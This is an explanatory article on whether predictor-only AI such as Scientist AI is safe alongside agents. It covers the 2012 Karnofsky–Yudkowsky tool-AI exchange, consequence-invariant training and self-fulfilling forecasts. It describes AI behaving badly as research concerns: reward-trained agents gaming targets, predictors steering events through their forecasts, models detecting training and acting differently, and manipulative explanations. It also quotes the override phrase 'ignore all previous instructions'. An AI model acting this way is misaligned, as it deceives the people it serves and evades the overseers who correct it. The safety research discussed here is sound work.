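# Predictor-only AI and agentic AI: whether systems that only predict are safe in a world that also has agents

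## What predictors and agents are, and how the dispute began

Predictor-only AI is a proposed way to build very capable AI that has no goals. In this debate, a predictor is a system that, given a question, outputs only an estimate of what is true or likely. An agent chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and a system can be more or less agentic. The most developed proposal for a predictor is Scientist AI, designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero.

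The proposal responds to a worry about goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent would have reason to keep itself running and gain control over its surroundings, because both help with almost any goal. A system without goals would have no such reason. They also observe that the leading AI companies are concentrating on agents. Anyone who builds a predictor will therefore release it into a mixed world, where people build and use both predictors and agents.

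### One outbreak, three systems

Suppose a new respiratory disease breaks out in a port city and the health ministry wants to stop it. An official asks a predictor how likely it is that weekly cases will fall below 100 by the end of the month if the city closes its schools for three weeks from Monday. The predictor returns a probability, say 0.6. The official can ask the same about masks, vaccinating dockworkers or doing nothing. People then choose a measure and carry it out.

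Now a programmer at the ministry writes a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly, stores the results and carries out actions. The code lists forty possible measures, gets the predictor's estimate for each, picks the measure with the highest number and sends the order through the ministry's systems. The next morning it adds the new case counts to the question and starts again. Nobody has retrained the predictor, and it answers each question just as it would have answered the official. But the system as a whole now chooses actions for their likely effects, which makes it an agent. Its goal is written in a line of code that an auditor can read. Bengio and colleagues list this arrangement among the ways a user could turn the design they propose into an agent, on purpose or by accident.

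Developers build a trained agent differently. They run a model through many thousands of simulated outbreaks and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. Here the model earns reward whenever reported cases fall. The developers then connect it to the ministry's e-mail, purchasing and public announcements. Because the system's goal is encoded in millions of internal settings shaped by training, rather than written in a line of code, the developers have to infer it from behaviour. Reducing testing would have earned as much reward as reducing infections, and training would have strengthened either habit. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of error goal misspecification, meaning that the stated target allows a reading its designers never intended.

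### The three ingredients of agency

In the same paper they divide agency into three "pillars", building on work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark. The first is affordances, meaning the actions available to a system and how much they let it change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent. A system with internet access has a great many, since the head of an organisation could today do the whole job remotely. The second pillar is intelligence, which covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning. The third is goal-directedness, the capacity to prefer one state of the world to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.

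The paper's example of a system without goals is a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories, trained to maximise log likelihood. This score is the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to what happened. If an event occurs with frequency *p* and the program reports *q*, its average score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when the program reports the true frequency, *q* = *p*. Suppose instead that the developers count the event double. The average score becomes 2*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so the best report for an event that occurs 30 per cent of the time is now 46 per cent. Bengio and colleagues regard the evenly weighted classifier as free of goals and the unevenly weighted one as having a preference. Their notion of goal-directedness therefore includes biases far milder than a plan to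 seize power.

They claim that a system needs all three ingredients to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would be enough to prevent most categories of loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer stop or correct an AI. In the outbreak case, a system might understand epidemics and have a goal but have no way to act. It might have a goal and a way to act but not understand epidemics. Or it might understand epidemics and have a way to act but have no preference about how the epidemic ends, which is what the designers of Scientist AI aim for.

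The claim rests on conceptual argument, and its wording does not cover some categories of risk. Another difficulty is that "removing" an ingredient may only mean having less of it, since they treat each ingredient as a matter of degree. As they acknowledge, a program confined to an isolated computer still has some affordances, because its operators read its output and act on it. The predictor in the ministry likewise affects the city through the official who acts on its number. Their answer is to build in redundancy by giving Scientist AI no goals and also very few affordances, although by their reasoning the absence of goals alone would be enough.

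### Base models, and how training adds goals

Predictors of a kind already exist in base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, before any training on instructions or rewards. During training, a base model receives a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and scores better the more probability it gave to the one that followed. This is the same evenly weighted score as in the classifier example, which is why Bengio and colleagues hold that a base model is not goal-directed.

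A base model predicts text, and text doesn't reliably describe the world. Given the opening lines of a forum post by someone who thinks an outbreak is a hoax, a good base model will continue with more about the hoax, because such posts usually do. Scientist AI, by contrast, is meant to estimate whether the claim is true. A base model can also produce goal-directed text. If a user writes a goal into the input, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably write next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the model as learning to simulate many different characters from its training text.

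Companies rarely offer the public a base model without further training. They usually add instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and suitable responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and training strengthens the kind they prefer. This further training scores the model on how its output affects a reader instead of on how well it predicts the next words. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider this change a main source of "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, because such rewards favour outputs that steer people over outputs that simply inform them. They also suspect that a base model, by imitating human writing, may take on human drives along with the style. This is a more guarded verdict on base models than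 the 2025 one.

Training on rewards makes models behave as though they had goals, but nobody has yet established what inside the model holds those goals. Marks and colleagues argue that later training draws out and refines one character, the Assistant, from among the many that the model can already simulate. Anthropic, which published their work, is less sure whether such training also gives the model goals of its own, separate from the character's. The essay series *Simulators vs Agents* concludes that real systems combine the properties of a tool, an agent and a simulator in proportions that depend on how their developers trained them.

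### The exchange of 2012

The dispute is older than these models. In the early 2010s the Singularity Institute, a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected that a superhuman AI would have a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and would reshape the world to increase that number. The institute proposed working out in advance a "Friendly" function, one in harmony with what humans want. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" why he would not recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's most able people had checked the argument for Friendliness, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also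 thought that the institute had neglected a safer option, which he called tool AI.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user does the driving and can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky generalised this into two short sets of instructions, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both systems first calculate, from a fixed body of data, which action would maximise some parameter. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way and which alternatives score well.

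The argument's strength is that it requires only a small change to the program. Wherever the calculation is a separate step in the code, the programmer can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to display. Neither of the tool's two steps then tells the program to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive people. He thought that nearly all existing software had this structure and that advanced AI probably would too. Such a tool would let people inspect its reasoning and try out a proposed utility function before putting it into an agent, which would provide the testing he found lacking in the institute's plan.

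*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had examined a related idea, the oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It found that even an oracle raised considerable problems of control. Karnofsky read the oracle as an agent trapped in a box, with drives that its keepers must contain, and insisted that his tool would have no drives to contain.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) replied for the institute that a tool would need the same specialists as an agent, because even displaying the result, which sounds harmless, could be dangerous. He did not say that a tool would be worse than an agent. A program that explains a plan of superhuman complexity has to choose among possible explanations, so it needs a model of the user and a criterion for a good explanation. Every criterion he considered could go wrong. In an example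 he borrowed from a commenter, a user asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible, and the system replies that death is certain and near. The user despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true and meets the request by ending the disease at no treatment cost. If the criterion were instead the goodness of the final outcome, the system might tell the user a falsehood that led them to act in the way it scored as good.

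Yudkowsky also argued that people may be unable to check a tool's recommendations. A chess computer's full explanation for a pawn move is a search tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as described, so anyone who approves the plan has to trust the tool. The tool also could not avoid the problem by trying every option, as Karnofsky's sketch of the program supposed. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years to get from the puzzle to a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A system that improves on human plans in every field would have to do original research of that kind, and its suggestions would depend on the shortcuts it had found.

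Karnofsky answered in the comments with a procedure based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. A program would compute the best policy and print it using a fixed routine that maximises nothing. People would then question the program about the policy's consequences and adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Only then would they carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's formula can only express goals about the system's own sensory input, so nobody knew how to make it plan for anything in the outside world, such as curing a patient. He also doubted that a fixed routine could convey an alien plan to people without some calculation of what they would understand.

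Neither man won outright, and they were arguing about a planner, not a predictor. Karnofsky's tool searches for the best action and then composes an explanation, and most of Yudkowsky's objections concern those two tasks. A predictor does neither. It returns a probability for a question someone else has framed, which leaves it almost no freedom in what to output, as Bengio and colleagues intend. Two of the objections also apply to predictors, because people may be unable to check the probability, and publishing it can change the event it describes.

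Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight in one respect. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had taken it as a likely reason why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks. After getting to know the field, he no longer believed that they had strong reasons of this kind. In withdrawing this guess about the experts, he did not concede that tools are unsafe.

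### A safe predictor and a safe world

In 2012, some readers raised an objection that applies even if the tool itself is safe. In the comments under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of his argument, one wrote that the technology for a general tool would also be the technology for a general agent, and that demand for agents would not shrink. Another wrote that people would build agents as soon as they could, even if safer alternatives existed. Gwern Branwen later gave economic reasons to expect this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky had anticipated a version of the objection in which developers race for power. He had answered that the proper remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which concedes that the tool would not stop them by itself.

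Whether a predictor is safe is therefore a separate question from whether a world that contains it is safe, and evidence about one may be of little use in answering the other. A proof about how developers train a predictor cannot establish how someone else's scaffold will use it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues limited their formal argument to harm that arises from misalignment within the predictor. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or rule out the predictor's use inside an agentic system.

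People hold four positions on the two questions, and a person can hold more than one. Bengio and his colleagues maintain that a pure predictor, trained without regard to what its answers cause, is a safe kind of AI. Critics reply that a predictor can be dangerous on its own, through the effects of its answers or because training has unintentionally produced a goal-seeking process inside it. Others see the danger outside the predictor, since a single uncontrolled agent, whoever builds it, could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Advocates of guardrails, including Bengio's group, want to use predictors to control agents by estimating the harm a proposed action would cause and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

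## The case that a pure predictor is a safe kind of AI

Bengio and his colleagues argue that a system can model goals without having them, just as an epidemiologist can forecast how smugglers will react to a port closure without wanting to smuggle anything. To predict people and machines well, a system needs a good model of their goals, plans and lies. If developers can train it to have that model without giving it a reason to adopt the goals, they get much of the knowledge of a very capable AI without the drives that would make it dangerous.

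In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a predictor-only AI without equations. It combined a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They expected it to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build still smarter systems safely. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues analyzed one component, the predictor, mathematically. They argued that its answers would be accurate and that training would very rarely produce a dangerous predictor. Earlier work on oracles looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas the new proposal is to control how the system learns, so that it probably never develops preferences that need containing.

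### From raw text to a probability

The design starts with the training data. A program rewrites every item as either a fact or a communication act, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results become facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that someone said or wrote something, along with the source, place and date. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a fact. A statement that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035 is recorded as a claim by a particular source.

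The forum post that calls the outbreak a hoax would become something like "a user of this forum wrote on 3 March that the outbreak is a hoax". This sentence is true whether or not the outbreak is real, so the predictor can learn from it without learning a falsehood. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. A record of that statement is evidence that the company made it, but leaves open whether the product is safe.

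The predictor still has to work out which claims are true. When a record shows that someone asserted X, the design requires training to treat X itself as a possible part of the explanation. X is a latent variable, which nobody observes directly and the system must infer from other evidence.

Suppose a health ministry's spokesman announces that an outbreak is under control. In this invented example, the other evidence makes that 50 per cent likely. Because ministries like to reassure people, he would make the announcement 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. The overall chance of the announcement is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the probability that the outbreak is under control, given the announcement, is 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6. A system that imitates spokesmen learns to make the announcement three times out of four, while a system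 that explains what spokesmen say learns to treat it as weak evidence and gives a probability of 60 per cent.

The 0.6 is a posterior, the probability obtained by updating a starting probability, or prior, on data. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to approximate the posterior given all its training data. The prior covers a huge range of causal models, which are programs that describe how some features of the world determine others, and it gives more weight to shorter programs. Each model then gains or loses weight according to how well it accounts for the data. If *P*₀ is the prior and *D* the training data, the target answer to a question about *y* in context *x* is *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*). Nobody can compute this exactly for so many models, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Training reduces a score, called the training objective, that reaches zero only if the network matches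 the posterior on every question.

For harder questions, another trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might matter. Asked about next month's cases, it might propose that a new variant spreads faster or that hospitals have stopped reporting at weekends. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages its answer over several sets of statements. Users can read the statements as an explanation of the answer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe this as a generator checked by a neutral estimator.

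Finally, a scaffold controls what the user sees, using written criteria that people can audit. It normally releases the probability, but it returns a "no prediction" symbol if a guardrail estimates that releasing the number would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the range of models and the data, and never on the answers' effects. An honest predictor can therefore be wrong. If every thermometer in the data reads two degrees too high and nothing else in the data reveals the fault, the predictor's temperature estimates will also be two degrees too high.

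### Explaining people instead of imitating them

Bengio and colleagues suspect that training a model to imitate human writing can give it human drives. LawZero cites Anthropic's finding that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way.

Contextualisation is supposed to break this link. For example, if a machine in a novel begs its owner not to switch it off, an ordinary base model is trained to write the machine's lines. The predictor instead receives a record that a particular novelist wrote those lines in a particular year. It is trained to find a good explanation for them, such as what novelists believe about machines and what readers enjoy, and never to speak as the machine. LawZero expects contextualisation to also weaken a common attack on chatbots, in which a user types "ignore all previous instructions", because the predictor would treat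 this only as a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero says this needs more study.

Because the predictor trains only on contextualised data, the design does not start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate raw text. It therefore loses a large head start. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor need not be less capable as a result, because rewriting the data adds information about sources without removing any. In principle, one could recover an ordinary next-word predictor from the finished system by asking it how probable each continuation of a text is. They call this an engineering requirement and have not verified it by experiment. If such a recovery is possible, the system would still contain the knowledge needed to imitate people, although it would not be trained to imitate them.

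Much depends on how the predictor interprets plain factual statements. Outside mathematics and measurement, the data consist mostly of claims, so a predictor might learn that "the vaccine is safe" means roughly "well-informed people would say that the vaccine is safe". The two readings almost always give the same answer, so ordinary tests would not distinguish them. They differ when well-informed people are mistaken or lying, which is when an honest predictor would be most valuable.

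Bengio and colleagues reply that a fact can explain far more than any single claim about it. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that fact helps to explain trial results, leaflets in many languages and patients' complaints of dizziness. A predictor that gave the statement "the drug lowers blood pressure" some other meaning would need a longer and less coherent account of the same evidence, which training penalises. This is a good reason to expect the fact to appear somewhere in the predictor's model, since even a model of expert opinion has to include whatever leads the experts to their opinions. The argument is weaker support for the view that the statement refers to the fact rather than to the experts' opinion.

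Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the general problem of getting a system to report what it believes when its training can check only some of its reports. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that separating facts from claims lets people ask what the system believes instead of what a human would say. On this view, the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The 2026 paper makes a more cautious case, treating the intended meaning of factual statements as an assumption and proposing ways to test it, such as pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about X or about someone's claim that X. It also notes that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in statements, so the design solves ELK only in part.

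Honesty of this kind does not make the predictor good. It could estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it would have no preference for following the principle. LawZero regards this indifference as an advantage, because a system with no moral preferences has no moral reason to distort its answers.

### Predicting consequences without being selected for them

Careful data would not be enough if training still rewarded the predictor for its effects on the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the result. The player could reliably get it right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor can also affect outcomes, because people act on its published answers. If its developers scored it on what happened after publication, they could end up rewarding it for answers that cause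 themselves to come true.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, which never favours a predictor because of the effects of its published answers. The rule applies to the training objective, the way the network updates and the choice between saved versions of the network. Suppose the ministry publishes forecasts from two versions for a month, and the developers keep the version whose forecasts came closer to the recorded cases. Their choice breaks the rule, although it looks like ordinary quality control, because the version they kept may have come closer by changing how people behaved. The developers have to compare the versions on a fixed set of data that neither could have influenced.

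The rule allows the predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. An official can ask how many people would stay at home if the ministry published a forecast of 5,000 cases. Training can score the answer for agreement with the posterior, just as it scores an answer about rain, but the rule forbids giving a predictor a better score because more people would stay at home. To separate accuracy from influence, the design treats a published answer as an intervention. The published number is set by hand, the predictor estimates what would follow, and those effects are not used to adjust the number. If people later observe the effects of a published forecast, the observation can be added to the data for a later training run as one more record.

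Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. They consider relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. A consequence-invariant training process treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike. A process that rewarded a predictor for bringing about heads would not be consequence-invariant, because the relabelled version would bring about tails and receive less reward.

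The worked example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals whatever probability the predictor publishes, if that is between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in this range makes itself accurate, so requiring accuracy does not stop the predictor from steering the counter. To steer it to +5, the predictor would publish high probabilities whenever the counter was below 5 and low ones whenever it was above. It would therefore push right at both +3 and −3. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry cannot do this, because swapping left and right turns +3 into −3, so a push right at +3 must come with an equal push left at −3.

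The same symmetry does not rule out steering the counter to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which they do not analyse. Real outcomes are seldom as evenly matched as left and right, so the example gives little idea of how much protection to expect in a setting such as a financial market.

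They prove in a few lines that the exact posterior has the symmetry. An imperfect network will usually lack it because its errors are lopsided, so they require the symmetry only of the training process, not of every predictor it produces. They admit that even this is hard to confirm from outside, and they leave the exact relation between the formal definition and the plain rule to future work. Developers can enforce the plain rule more easily, since they can inspect their own training code for any signal that depends on consequences.

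### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

No real network will match the posterior exactly, so the case needs an argument about imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues first ask the designers to name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and to set a limit on how much the predictor may raise the odds of that event. They count a predictor as dangerous if using it with its guardrail, over the whole period of use, would raise the odds by more than that limit compared with a system that never answers.

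Developers start training from random settings and feed in the data in random order, so the same recipe could produce many different predictors. To work out how often it would produce a dangerous one, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by training score, so that all the predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. They then define two quantities.

- **R_shell** describes predictors before any training, when their settings are still random. In each band, some fraction of these random predictors is dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
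- **C_bad** describes what training does to that fraction. It is an upper limit on how many times more common training can make dangerous predictors within a band.

Their main result, Theorem 5.26, holds at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose that at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band (R_shell), and that training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common (C_bad). The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion instead, the bound rises to 1, which is no limit at all because no probability can exceed 1.

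Once one assumes that C_bad exists, the proof is simple algebra, as Bengio and colleagues say. By definition, training multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band by at most C_bad, and that fraction is at most R_shell before training. After training, the fraction is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so in any mixture of bands. But the assumption requires only that C_bad be finite, so C_bad could be as large as a billion. The theorem can therefore hold for a training process that usually produces dangerous predictors. The safety case depends on informal reasons for thinking that both C_bad and R_shell are small.

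#### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor might act as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harmful event might be severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Bengio and colleagues suppose that this would take about 100 harmful replies to each user, so the predictor would have to misjudge about 10,000 harmful replies as safe. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

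This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor with a general blind spot for slow psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw, and the relevant fraction would then be closer to one in a hundred than to 10^−20,000.

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric version of the argument. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question the predictor can answer. A dangerous predictor's arrow has to point unusually far in the few directions that matter for the harm. If 10,000 out of a billion questions matter and the arrow points in a random direction, those 10,000 questions account on average for one hundred-thousandth of its squared length. The appendix's formula puts the chance that they account for at least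 one thousandth of it below 10^−780,000.

These numbers are tiny only if the arrow points in a random direction. If errors about some unusual kind of harm barely affect the training score, predictors with nearly equal scores can differ widely in those directions, and dangerous ones may be common. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric argument can fail in this way. As a partial remedy, they require training to give a minimum weight to questions about the harmful event. This helps with harms the designers have thought to name.

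#### Why training should not favour them

The argument for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. Training rewards a predictor for explaining the data well and giving coherent answers. It includes no signal about which of two equally good predictors would cause harm if people used it, so it does not directly favour the dangerous one. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared a feature that training responds to. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for such features by checking whether the quantities that guide training also predict which networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

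The most persuasive part of the case is that the design forbids reinforcement learning on real outcomes. Such training is a known cause of trouble because it directly rewards a system for steering those outcomes. Other causes may exist, however. Critics point to inner optimisers, which are goal-seeking processes that training might favour because they predict well.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is hard to compute because it concerns random, untrained networks that happen to score as well as trained ones, and nobody will find such a network by drawing random settings. They mention methods from statistical physics that might estimate such rare cases. They also say that one could refute the claim that R_shell is small by training many predictors, searching for dangerous ones with similar scores, and seeing whether they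 are common. Finding none would not prove the claim, because dangerous predictors might be rare or the search might be poor.

#### Accuracy as a second route to safety

Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. As computing power grows, the predictor should approach the posterior, and its safety should approach that of the posterior behind the same guardrail. On this basis, Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that a Scientist AI would become safer as developers gave it more computing power. They also cited experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception with more training. If the claim holds, adding computing power would serve both the developer who wants a more capable system and the regulator who wants a safer one, whose aims conflict under most other approaches.

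For this fallback, Bengio and colleagues assume that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask. From this they derive a property they call epistemic caution. In one version, the predictor fails to be cautious on a question if it assigns a probability above 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90, or below 5 per cent when the posterior is above 10. Such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. The derivation is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and it does not show how much training is enough.

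The posterior must also be safe over long use behind the guardrail, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and small increases in risk can accumulate. If 1,000 released answers each raise the log odds of disaster by 0.001, too little for the guardrail to detect, and the effects add up, the total increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Bengio and colleagues state that designers have to check or assume that this does not happen, and they leave the choice of a cumulative limit to later work.

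### What the safety case excludes

The argument covers only misalignment within the predictor, so it leaves out misuse, such as someone asking an honest predictor which of two poisons is harder to detect. The guardrail might block that answer, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Bengio and colleagues also exclude harm from honest error, when the predictor lacks the data or computing power to get an answer right and its mistakes follow no pattern. An example would be a wrong forecast that leads the ministry to reopen the port too early.

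The argument also does not cover agentic scaffolds or groups of interacting predictors. The ministry's scaffold could cause a disaster even if every estimate it received were honest. And if the ministry, the port authority and a neighbouring city each publish forecasts that take the others' forecasts into account, the proof for a single predictor does not extend to the group. People in a mixed world will build scaffolds and run many predictors, so the argument does not cover much of how they would use the technology.

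The paper also sets aside questions designed to trick the system, and priors or training data engineered to lead to harmful answers. It measures danger by the posterior rather than by what would happen in the world. If nothing in the data indicates that a chemical is toxic, the posterior will miss the hazard, and a predictor that recommends the chemical may count as safe under the theorem.

LawZero's July announcement of the paper (LawZero, 2026) states most of these limits and calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is a stronger claim than the argument supports. In the theory, training towards the posterior improves both. In use, a guardrail that withholds risky answers makes the system less helpful, and a developer who wanted more sales could relax it.

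### What existed by December 2026

LawZero began with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source AI models first, then ask donors, governments or AI companies for the resources to train a system on the scale of the leading models. He thought that scale was necessary because a predictor that monitors an agent has to be at least as smart as the agent.

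The 2026 paper presents a specification and a set of arguments, but no trained system. It lists requirements for the training objective and for contextualisation, which is how the data is processed, but gives no working method for either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that training an honest system requires changing only the training objective and the data processing. The paper leaves testing to future work, including tests of whether the predictor understands factual statements as intended. It suggests that researchers could retrain an existing language model on contextualised data. This would not be the full design, but it could show whether the method makes models safer or more accurate than ordinary training does.

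The one experimental paper on LawZero's list of research in late November 2026 is about ordinary language models. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a particular sentence, either by masking part of the activity or by adding random noise. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, all the models could pick it out easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell masking from noise. Developers sometimes use this kind of masking during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently afterwards. The experiment gives a reason to worry about existing models but does not test whether Scientist AI would avoid the problem.

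The list includes no experiment on a trained Scientist AI predictor, though LawZero may have unpublished work. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio were still writing about the "design requirements" of Scientist AI. They placed the predictor in a larger system with separate monitoring, limits on what agents can access, and human approval for important decisions.

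## The case that a predictor can be dangerous on its own

A predictor could do harm in three ways even if nobody built any other AI. Publishing a forecast can bring about the event it describes, training can produce a network that pursues its own goal, and the predictor's prior can favour theories in which goal-seeking beings control the answers. Bengio and his colleagues have replied to all three objections, some more successfully than others.

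### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a sound savings bank does not keep enough cash to repay every depositor on the same day. Each Monday a predictor publishes the probability of a run on the bank that week. If it publishes 5 per cent, most people leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 5 per cent. If it publishes 98 per cent, people hurry to withdraw before the cash is gone, and the chance is 98 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second ruins the bank. It is a self-fulfilling prediction because publishing it makes it accurate.

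The two forecasts do not earn the same log score. In natural logarithms, the expected scores are:

- calm forecast: 0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 ≈ −0.199
- run forecast: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098

Scores closer to zero are better. A system that chose its forecasts to maximise its score, counting the effects of publishing, would therefore publish 98 per cent and cause the run. It would do this without any hostility to the bank, because the run is the more certain outcome here and more certain outcomes are easier to score well on. If the accurate calm forecast were 1 per cent, its expected score would be about −0.056, and the same system would publish that forecast and keep the bank open.

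Such a system can even gain by publishing a forecast that is wrong. The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, provided the report doesn't change that probability. Suppose depositors at another bank react more gently, so that a forecast of *q* makes the chance of a run 0.12 + 0.6*q*. The only accurate forecast is 30 per cent, with an expected score of about −0.611. A forecast of 6 per cent scores better, at about −0.491, although the chance of a run is then nearly 16 per cent. The lower forecast calms depositors and makes the week more predictable, which improves the score by more than understating the risk reduces it. Under squared error, another proper scoring rule, the best forecast is zero, although the true chance is then 12 per cent.

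Bengio and colleagues accepted the danger in 2025, writing that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might score well by making the world more predictable. They reply that nobody should train a predictor that way. Consequence-invariant training uses only fixed records, such as the histories of banks that failed or survived before training began, so a network that tends to make alarming forecasts would not score better because of bank runs those forecasts might later cause. This answers the objection as long as nobody uses later outcomes to select which networks to keep.

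### How selection can bring the incentive back

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how easily a learner comes to exploit its effects on its own data. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and they looked for training changes that would reveal such incentives.

In their first test, a small program predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction was zero for both. But whenever the program predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable at the next step. This false prediction added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error immediately and reduced the error only at the next step. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's settings to reduce the current error, kept to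 the accurate prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. In large populations, the programs often learned to make the false prediction, even though the scoring had not changed.

The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a program played against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating at the current step but reduced the next step's reward by a full point. Because the learning method counted only the current reward, the program should always have defected. It almost always did, but when population-based training was added, it often cooperated. Another method, Q-learning, failed the test even without selection between copies. In three runs out of five, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.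 It was learning from its own recent behaviour, in which cooperation usually followed cooperation, so cooperating appeared to earn more.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. Only the stronger recommenders, then, were exploiting the incentive to change users.

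As a countermeasure, the team tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any manipulation. This brought behaviour in both small tests close to normal, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent when a population of ten faced selection at every step. The countermeasure did not work in the news simulation.

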